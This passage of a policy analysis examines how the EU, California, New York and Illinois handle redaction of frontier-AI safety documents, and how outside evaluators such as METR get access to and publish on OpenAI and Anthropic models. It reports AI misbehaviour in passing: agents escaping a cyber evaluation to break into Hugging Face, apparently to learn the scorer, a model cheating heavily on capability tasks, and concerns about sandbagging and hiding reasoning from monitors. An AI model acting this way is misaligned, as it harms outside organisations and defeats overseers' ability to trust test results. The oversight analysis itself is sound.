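The model report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Officials can use these samples to judge whether the company scored its model fairly. In a test of weapons knowledge, though, the samples would be real questions with the model's answers, which could reveal sensitive information.

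The public gets much less information than regulators do. A company publishes a summary of each document only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report must still describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment in general terms.

A company that doesn't sign must prove its compliance some other way. The AI Office would then have to use Article 91 to get the details that signatories hand over routinely.

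### Access to the Commission's file

Under the European Commission regulation, if the Commission suspects a violation, it sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to answer, in no more than 50 pages, and can then ask to see the evidence. There are two levels of access. The company itself gets every document mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the company names in advance, get every document on the file without redactions.

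These outsiders can't be employees of the company and can't tell it what they have read. If they take a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must report it. The Commission can also make them read the documents on its own premises.

The arrangement resembles an American protective order. It gives a developer a technical expert who can read the secret evidence, and a British special advocate has no such expert. In the imaginary cyber test, an outside engineer with the full logs could probably find the leftover password in an afternoon.

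However, access doesn't extend to the confidential information and internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel. If the AI Office had run the cyber test itself, it could argue that the logs belong in that category and disclose only what it needed to prove its case. The company would then have to persuade the EU's judges that it couldn't defend itself without the logs.

In exceptional cases the Commission can also withhold a document from the outside experts, after weighing the company's right to be heard against the harm disclosure would do to the document's supplier. This test covers only harm to the supplier, so the Commission would have to rely on Article 78's protection of public security to withhold an answer key about nerve agents.

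### The first requests

The Commission first used these powers within a month of receiving them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 connects the figure of 30 with security instead, but Mondaq's account is more detailed. If Mondaq is right, the number of companies that had to answer questions about security is not public.

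Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* points out that the requests came a few weeks after several widely reported security incidents at AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, discussed them at a summit in Dublin in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI about the agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that broke into three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

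That is only modest evidence that companies provide more when legally required to than when asked to volunteer, because the public can't see whether the compulsory answers were any fuller. Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October and had not named the companies, and added that a request doesn't establish a violation.

Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts also dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all, probably because the Act's duties concern models on the EU market and both break-ins happened during testing. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If she is wrong, the AI Office has no clear right to the records of tests that go badly before release, which are the records it would most want to read.

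### California's rules on redaction

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, puts most of its duties on companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set their danger thresholds. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

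The company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. No clause requires it to send the unredacted text to the state.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives other documents in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends it a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone's life is in immediate danger. The state's public-records law exempts these summaries and reports, as well as whistleblower reports.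 From 2027, a yearly public report will contain anonymised, combined information about incidents.

Andrea Martinez, writing for a law review at American University, objects that the right to redact applies only to documents a company publishes. A developer's report to the state might therefore contain secrets it promised a business partner it would protect. The records exemption partly addresses her concern, since a competitor can't get the report by requesting it. But the exemption wouldn't excuse a breach of contract with the partner, and SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature and the federal government after considering the risks.

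Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents SB 813 as the first American framework for independent assessments of AI risk. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set up a process by 2028 for approving expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. An approved auditor will send the agency and the legislature a yearly report that summarises its methods. It may redact that report on nearly the same grounds as SB 53 allows, and must likewise explain its redactions and keep the full text for five years.

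Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to join a public register. The auditor must give its report to the company it audited, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

### New York and Illinois

New York lawmakers first planned to let officials see more than California does. The version of the RAISE Act described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, as closer to California's law. Under that version, developers may redact sensitive details but must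 explain why and keep the full records for five years, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

The legislature also dropped a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. But a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules on what companies must report or publish, so New York could ask for more detailed documents without passing another law.

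Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315. From 1 January 2028, the law will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The law firm Akerman sees the audits as addressing a weakness in the California and New York laws, which have no clear way to verify that a company follows its framework.

The state will still not automatically receive the auditor's unredacted report. The developer keeps it for as long as the model is in use plus five years, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public and national security, according to McDermott's *Illinois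 advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The local station Rewind 93.5 reported that lawmakers amended the bill's protections for proprietary information after hearing concerns from several groups, including Anthropic.

Under Illinois's SB 315, large developers must send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months, and frontier developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The law exempts "specified information" from the state's freedom-of-information act, according to the synopsis in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

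| Law and document | Who gets the full text | Who gets a redacted text | Permitted grounds | Who can challenge a redaction | Is the regulator's copy exempt from public requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code: framework and model report | AI Office | Public, as a summary | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information | AI Office, which can compare both versions | No blanket exemption; officials can cite security, commercial interests and investigations |
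| California SB 53: framework and risk summaries | Developer keeps it for five years | State and public | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Attorney general, in court | State holds no fuller copy; incident and internal-use reports are exempt |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027: framework and risk summaries | Developer keeps it for five years | Public | Sensitive details, with an explanation | Attorney general | At least the general exemptions for trade secrets and safety |
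| Illinois SB 315, from 2028: audit report | Developer keeps it while the model is in use, plus five years | Two state offices and the public | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public and national security | Attorney general, in court | Partly, for "specified information" |
| California SB 813, after 2028: auditor's yearly report | Auditor keeps it for five years | State agency and legislature | As in SB 53 | No procedure in the law | No exemption in the law itself |

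### The federal bill

Congress could replace this patchwork with the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the bill as an attempt to make up for the lack of accountability in Executive Order 14409. Congress had not passed it as of December 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

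Another bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, may have better prospects after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the bill so that it overrides only state laws that are less strict. The new version would also widen incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help to build their successors. Trahan's Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes.

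The threshold of computing operations in these laws and bills is public, unlike the one in the White House's classified process. De Mooy compares it to the encryption key lengths in export-control rules, which were public for decades while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She accepts that the threshold is only a screen, because later training can make a model more dangerous without crossing it. But developers can work out in advance whether the law applies to them.

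### When the developer redacts first

The company that makes the first redaction usually has the most to lose from publication, as the TSA did. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to hold back any model that helps beginners complete a certain percentage of the steps towards making a pathogen, but blacks out the percentage, citing public safety. Readers can't tell whether the threshold is 20% or 80%, though neither figure would help an attacker.

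SB 53 provides partial safeguards against dishonest redaction. A redaction must be necessary, the company must explain it, and a knowingly false explanation could break the law's ban on misleading statements. The company must also keep the full text, which may be the strongest safeguard. A company that expects the attorney general or a plaintiff to compare that text with the redacted version one day has a reason to redact honestly. The Meta litigation showed how useful old drafts can be to a court.

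But nobody independent has to read the full text before or soon after the model's release, when it matters. The explanation SB 53 requires is a bit like a Vaughn index, except that no judge reviews it. Only the attorney general can sue, and he would have to suspect a violation without seeing the redacted text. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation. Illinois will charge up to $3 million for a repeated violation, according to a fact sheet from the software distributor Carahsoft. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

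The auditor in Illinois will be an independent reader, but the developer redacts the auditor's report before the state gets it. Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. SB 315 requires less disclosure than this comparison suggests, because a listed company can't black out parts of its auditor's opinion.

Once the European Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can check confidentiality claims more thoroughly. It can make a company justify its claims document by document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each piece of information removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object before officials can order disclosure. None of this applies to the summaries that developers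 publish under the code, but the AI Office has the full version to compare them with.

There is a fair argument for letting the developer redact first. Its staff know which sentence would lead an attacker to an unrepaired fault, and a state emergency office may not have anyone who does. If the office did the redacting, it would also have to hold and protect the full text.

### The regulator's archive as a target

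Hackers have broken into government systems that held companies' sensitive files before. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had stolen documents companies had submitted to get Covid-19 vaccines approved. The hackers leaked some online after altering a few to damage trust in the vaccines. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system run by CISA, which now helps build the classified AI benchmark. American chemical plants had used the system to file assessments of their own security weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken the assessments but couldn't rule out that they had seen them.

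An archive of model reports would be at least as attractive to attackers. Every developer already stores its own dangerous test results, but the AI Office holds samples from many developers in one place, so a single break-in could reveal where the safeguards of several companies fail.

The laws contain three kinds of protection. Some limit what the regulator collects. California and Illinois ask for summaries of internal risks instead of the underlying tests, so a thief would find less. Others limit who can read the material. SB 53 restricts the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know, and the EU's outside experts must maintain security protocols or risk dismissal. The EU can also avoid making copies by testing a model on the company's own computers or having people read the company's file in a room in Brussels.

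Article 78 requires officials to delete information when they no longer need it, but the European Commission could still keep it for years. The Commission has five years to fine a company for a violation, and up to ten if it keeps investigating, and it could reasonably say that it needs the evidence until then. The answers to a weapons test may remain dangerous for that whole period.

SB 813 gives sensitive details the least protection of these laws. An auditor applying for approval must tell the state which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The right to redact covers only the later yearly reports. The text in GovBuddy has no need-to-know rule or public-records exemption for applications, so an auditor would have to rely on California's general exemptions. The agency has until 2028 to decide what applicants must submit, and could accept a description of each test without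 its questions and answers.

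## What do outside auditors see, and what may they publish?

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors. Until then, an auditor in the United States has roughly the rights in its contract with the developer. The contract covers access to the model, information about the model and the company, and freedom to publish. A developer can be generous with one of these and strict with another. Someone with an ordinary ChatGPT account can publish almost any result but sees very little, while METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has read unredacted internal reports under contracts that let the developer stop it from publishing some of its conclusions.

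### Access, information and time

The EU's code of practice tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a taxonomy to clarify this. It covers access to the model, information about the model, and the time evaluators are given for their work.

An evaluator with *black-box* access sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. *White-box* access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it. Refusals and safety filters can hide what a model is able to do, so even a black-box evaluator can learn a lot if the company supplies a version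 without them.

An evaluator who has the company's own test results, its training data and the details of its safeguards can look for blind spots in the company's tests instead of repeating them. Time is often the tightest constraint. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest evaluations in the taxonomy run to more than 20 working days.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in ability. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as when a release decision depends on the result. The taxonomy doesn't cover freedom to publish, so a developer could offer AL3 and still keep every finding secret.

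### What an audit can conclude

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much confidence to place in it.

| Level | Typical length and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need expert elicitation; gaps between paperwork and practice; concealment |
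| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, unredacted safety documents, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware |
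| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several audit teams | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if companies and others invested soon.

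The main difference between the two lower levels is that an AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, while an AAL-2 auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. Audits at either level can catch honest mistakes but are unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's co-authors work at METR, so the classification isn't independent, though AAL-1 is a modest grade.

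### METR's evaluations for OpenAI

METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 to judge whether it posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. OpenAI let METR see the model's reasoning and answered an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR needed it to confirm. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of that reasoning helped show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The checklist answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

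OpenAI reviewed METR's report before METR published it. Lucas Sato of METR later said that METR had removed details and wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI on 1 August. He said the removals did not affect the report's conclusions or tone.

For its next OpenAI evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of the company's assurances. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR wrote that it had not verified these statements and was assuming they were true. Readers can therefore see which of METR's conclusions depend on them.

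METR (2026) gave a fuller account of who controlled publication of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

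METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The two sides understood informally that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

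METR was free to publish anything that rested only on public facts, but it based its overall judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared, because it had no robust measurement of its own. Under terms like these, a company can block more of an auditor's report the more the auditor learns from inside the company.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues examined "sabotage", meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. They presented the report as practice for possible future duties under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and found the risk from Claude Opus 4 and similar models to be very low but not negligible.

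METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed. METR had read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of its test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. Anthropic also answered follow-up questions and filled in METR's checklist. METR published the checklist questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers to them.

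One of those answers turned out to be doubtful. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure may teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had no reason to suspect dishonesty, but it had accepted a similar assurance from OpenAI without checking. The episode is a good argument for giving auditors the time and the right to ask follow-up questions.

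METR also wanted to compare the checklist with what employees believed. Anthropic let it contact staff who had not seen the company's answers, but METR managed to interview only one of them before publication. That employee's account matched the answers reasonably well. METR couldn't directly verify some other evidence, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models.

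Anthropic then asked METR for a public opinion on the redactions. METR applied four tests:

- how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind
- whether the stated reasons were convincing
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any removed passage affected METR's disagreements with the report

The removed passages covered technical matters such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters its data. METR found the redactions justified and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. The only redactions METR named as material to its own assessment were details of how Opus 4 differed from the models before and after it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note that it had shared an estimate of those differences with METR. Readers still have to trust METR on this point, but the note makes that clear to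 them.

Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a mutual nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing. The following spring's terms were clearer, but they were worse in giving Anthropic a general power to veto publication, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, discloses. During Anthropic's check, METR rephrased one minor criticism because the original wording revealed too much about changes in training. METR said it wanted future contracts to limit companies to redactions.

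Two terms made the veto less dangerous. METR could tell readers if Anthropic had removed anything from the review, and Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people would have known to ask why. Without the second term, outsiders would see only the reviews a company allowed, so they couldn't judge its record on vetoes.

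The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, and METR was a bit more critical this time. It thought Anthropic could publish some of one passage with little downside, and it would have labelled another as redacted for operational security as well as public safety. METR also noted that Anthropic had privately told it things that the report left out altogether, and that it had not judged whether those omissions were appropriate. A review of redactions covers only what a company wrote down and then removed, so a company that wanted to avoid criticism could leave an awkward fact out of the first draft.

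METR (2026) published two versions of its Opus 4.6 review, one on Anthropic's February draft and one on its March revision. The second version dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones after Anthropic changed its report. METR listed the dropped criticisms, so readers can see what Anthropic fixed in response. The review came after the model's release, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

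### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had its own evidence and disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August.

METR's investigators examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and messages. They reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Hugging Face could tell from its own systems that someone had broken in, but it could hardly have learned the motive from them. The public depends on records that OpenAI held, and on METR's interpretation of them, to know the motive.

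METR called the work an "independent investigation". The phrase describes who did the analysis, but it doesn't establish that METR could have published over OpenAI's objection. METR had also described its June evaluation as independent, although OpenAI could have blocked some of its conclusions. In the monitoring review that summer, OpenAI could also remove passages from the public summary.

### What the companies promised in 2026

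Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It commits the company to publishing regular risk reports and, in certain circumstances, to having outside experts review them publicly. Those reviewers are to receive the report with minimal or no redactions. The policy's commitment is firmer on what reviewers can see than on what gets published, and Anthropic decides how to amend the policy.

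Anthropic has at least put the arrangement into practice. In May, METR (2026) published a review of only the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, again in an original and an updated version. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also drew on the private answers and redacted passages it had seen for the Opus 4.6 review. A repeat reviewer can notice when a company's account changes, but also has more to lose from falling out with the company.

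In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Embedding would address a problem METR raised in its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. If a future model misbehaves less in tests, outsiders will need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether it has improved or learned to evade monitoring.

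In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR and three other evaluators assess its internal models. The company may withhold information on several broad grounds, so an evaluator with inside access could still be denied a record it needs. It's too early to tell how often OpenAI will use these exceptions.

The external audits promised in the White House accord are voluntary, and nobody can enforce the promise in court. The accord sets an end-of-December deadline for hiring an auditor but leaves the hiring to the companies, which is the arrangement that Brundage and colleagues most want to replace.

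### Tests that the developer may not see

Auditors also have information to keep secret, above all their test items. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's questions and the model's answers without the evaluator's consent. They also suggest adding *canary* data, distinctive text that later helps reveal whether a model has trained on the material. METR put a canary string at the end of both of its sabotage reviews.

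In 2024, developers and UK AISI argued over how much the institute should disclose about its tests. Several companies had agreed the previous November to let governments test their models. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies were pressing the institute to explain which tests it was running, how long they would take and how it would give feedback. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not given the institute access to models before release. The institute later gained access while keeping its methods secret. By November 2024, it and its American counterpart had jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and by the end of 2025 UK AISI had assessed 30 models.

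The companies' questions were partly reasonable. A developer planning a release needs to know how long a test will take, and telling it reveals nothing sensitive. It also has a legitimate interest in whether the test works. When METR reviewed some of the failures in its Codex-Max evaluation, it found seven problematic tasks. Leaving them out raised the estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A less careful evaluator might have missed these faults. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in the draft findings and put its objections on record. The company could then challenge a bad result without a copy of the whole test, and a vetted third party could inspect the disputed items.

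### Leaks and captured auditors

Developers have good reasons to control what auditors see. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who can retrain a model and examine its safety filters learns things that would help an attacker. Even grey-box access can reveal details of a model's design to a competitor. A malicious evaluator could also misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

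Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort these dangers for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They list seven:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering with the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

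They then give a provisional severity rating to each combination of these dangers and six types of access, which range from simple queries to access to the computers that run the model. For each danger, they propose technical, procedural or contractual controls and assign them to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, an evaluator who needs access to a model's internals for two weeks could get a temporary account that expires on the last day. A developer that refuses access "for security reasons" can then be asked which danger it has in mind and why the matching control isn't enough.

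The ratings are based on workshops and consultations, not on a count of actual leaks. There were three workshops, and 39 experts took part in all. Google supported the project. The framework covers only closed models and private evaluators. All seven dangers arise from what somebody might do with access, and they don't include the danger that an auditor softens a finding to keep its access.

That second danger is familiar from accounting. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and evaluators depend on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money. A rule that payment can't depend on the result helps, but an auditor may still worry about the next contract. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10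 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below that limit with so few clients. They propose public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and an oversight body that can inspect the auditors.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) find that using in-house auditors exposes less of a company's sensitive information than using outside ones, but raises more doubts about independence. They suggest mixed teams, in which an internal head of audit can give the outside specialists different levels of access.

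Security is a good reason for strict control over access and over particular passages in a report, but a much weaker reason for a veto over the whole report. If METR said that it disagreed with a company's risk assessment, that wouldn't help a thief or a competitor, even if the evidence had to stay secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions, and that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. So far, there is no sign in METR's record that OpenAI or Anthropic has used its power over METR's reports to change a conclusion. But METR has mostly agreed with them that the risks were low, so nobody yet knows what either company would do with a report that a finished model is too dangerous to release.

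## How can a public report be useful when details are left out?

Even an auditor who is free to publish everything will usually leave the test items and any working attacks out of a public report. Readers can still judge the result if the rest of the report is detailed enough. Suppose a government institute announces that a new model answered 60 of 100 secret virology questions correctly. Readers can't tell from that score alone whether the model is dangerous.

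### What a reader needs

To be useful without the details, a public report has to tell readers which threat was tested and what score would be concerning. A score of 60 is worrying if the questions cover the practical steps where amateurs fail, but much less worrying if they come from an undergraduate course.

The number and type of tasks matter too. Someone guessing at 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each would get about 25 right, but almost none if the questions were open-ended.

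A public report can also cover validation, meaning who wrote the questions, who checked the answers and how the scoring worked. If a second AI model graded the answers, ISED wants evaluators to name that model, give its prompt and report how many of its grades people checked. An automated grader can make the same mistake throughout a test.

A human baseline helps readers interpret a model's score. A score of 60 is alarming if virologists average 40 on the same questions, but it may not be if they average 90. The baseline also needs some explanation. The AI Security Institute considers whether its human subjects had internet access, how much time they had, how expert they were and whether they had a reason to try hard.

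Readers also need to know how much effort testers put into eliciting the model's abilities. Testers can miss an ability if they put in too little effort, and they can overstate it if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score. The institute therefore uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

The uncertainty in a score is the easiest item to report, and readers need it to compare models. ISED points out that a model scoring 87 out of 100 may be no better than one scoring 83.

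Finally, the tester should explain what it removed and why, so that readers can allow for the missing material. If it withholds the three worst transcripts without saying so, readers may assume that the published ones include the worst.

### Three reporting schemes

The ISED post gives evaluators advice from an international network of government testing bodies that includes Canada's AI Safety Institute. It starts from maximum transparency and lists five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. Under this advice, the public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can get more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need the full findings, including the vulnerabilities. If the test questions are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can write synthetic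 examples that resemble them.

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is narrower and more exacting. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks in the reports that developers publish with their models, and 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society advised on it. Its criteria fall under six headings: the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Under STREAM, a developer should publish an example question with its answer rather than the whole set. The standard also covers information that companies rarely volunteer, such as how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed.

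*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a test. An audit card is a structured summary that can stand alone or form part of a longer report. It covers who the auditors are, what they tested, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout.

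| What the reader needs | ISED | STREAM | Audit cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelled | Purpose, risk and context of use | Link to a threat, and results that would rule an ability in or out | Goal, scope and assumptions about the threat |
| Number and type of tasks | Detailed description of the dataset | Number, distribution and format of items, with an example | Left to guidance on each kind of test |
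| Validation | How the evaluator built and checked the dataset; human checks on automated grading | Checks on the answer key and on the graders | Justification of methods; independent review |
| Human baseline | Not on the list | Details of the people and their scores, or a reason for having none | Left to guidance on each kind of test |
| Elicitation effort | Model settings and prompts | Methods used and safeguards bypassed | Access, computing power, time and funding |
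| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals for almost every test | Uncertainty measure and number of runs | Limitations in words |
| What the tester removed and why | Advice on what to withhold, but no list of omissions | No heading of its own | Redaction permitted, but no list of omissions |

STREAM is the most useful for judging the test. Audit cards are more useful for judging the tester, who might have ties to the company or have had access to the model for only three days. ISED's guidance is the most useful for deciding what to leave out of a report.

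None of the three separately requires an itemised list of omissions. The Vaughn index is such a list for withheld government records, and a one-page version would suit most evaluations. It might have a line for each withheld part, giving its length, the reason for withholding it and who has seen the full version.

### What existing reports omit

Staufer and colleagues compared their template with 20 evaluation reports from October 2023 to February 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. They scored each report on each of nine components, giving 0 points if it was omitted, 1 if it was covered minimally and 2 if it was covered comprehensively. A report could earn full marks by admitting that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why, so the scores measure openness, not the quality of the test.

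The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the testers had examined (1.25). They scored lowest on the auditors' access and resources (0.35) and on the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid. Only 7 of the 20 reports specified what access or resources the auditors had. Only 3 gave any details about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned the people hired for human baselines. None stated when its findings would go out of date, for example after further training of the model.

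The joint British and American government reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 were among the best, each averaging about 1.2, but they also scored zero on integrity. Scores varied widely even within a single company, with Google DeepMind's four documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

Secrecy explains few of these omissions, because a sentence about who paid for a test, or how many days the testers had, can't help anyone make a pathogen. One of the ten experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed blamed lack of time and a belief that the technical details were enough. Most rules didn't call for such information either. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that the team checked, only 8 called for details about the integrity of the process and 2 for details about the auditors' access.

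The team chose the 20 reports for their focus on advanced systems, and its three-point scale leaves out a lot of detail. Reporting has also changed since the study. METR's later reviews, for example, describe both METR's access and how much control the developer had over the text. But the study shows how much a tester could add to a report without disclosing anything sensitive.

### The GAO's covert test

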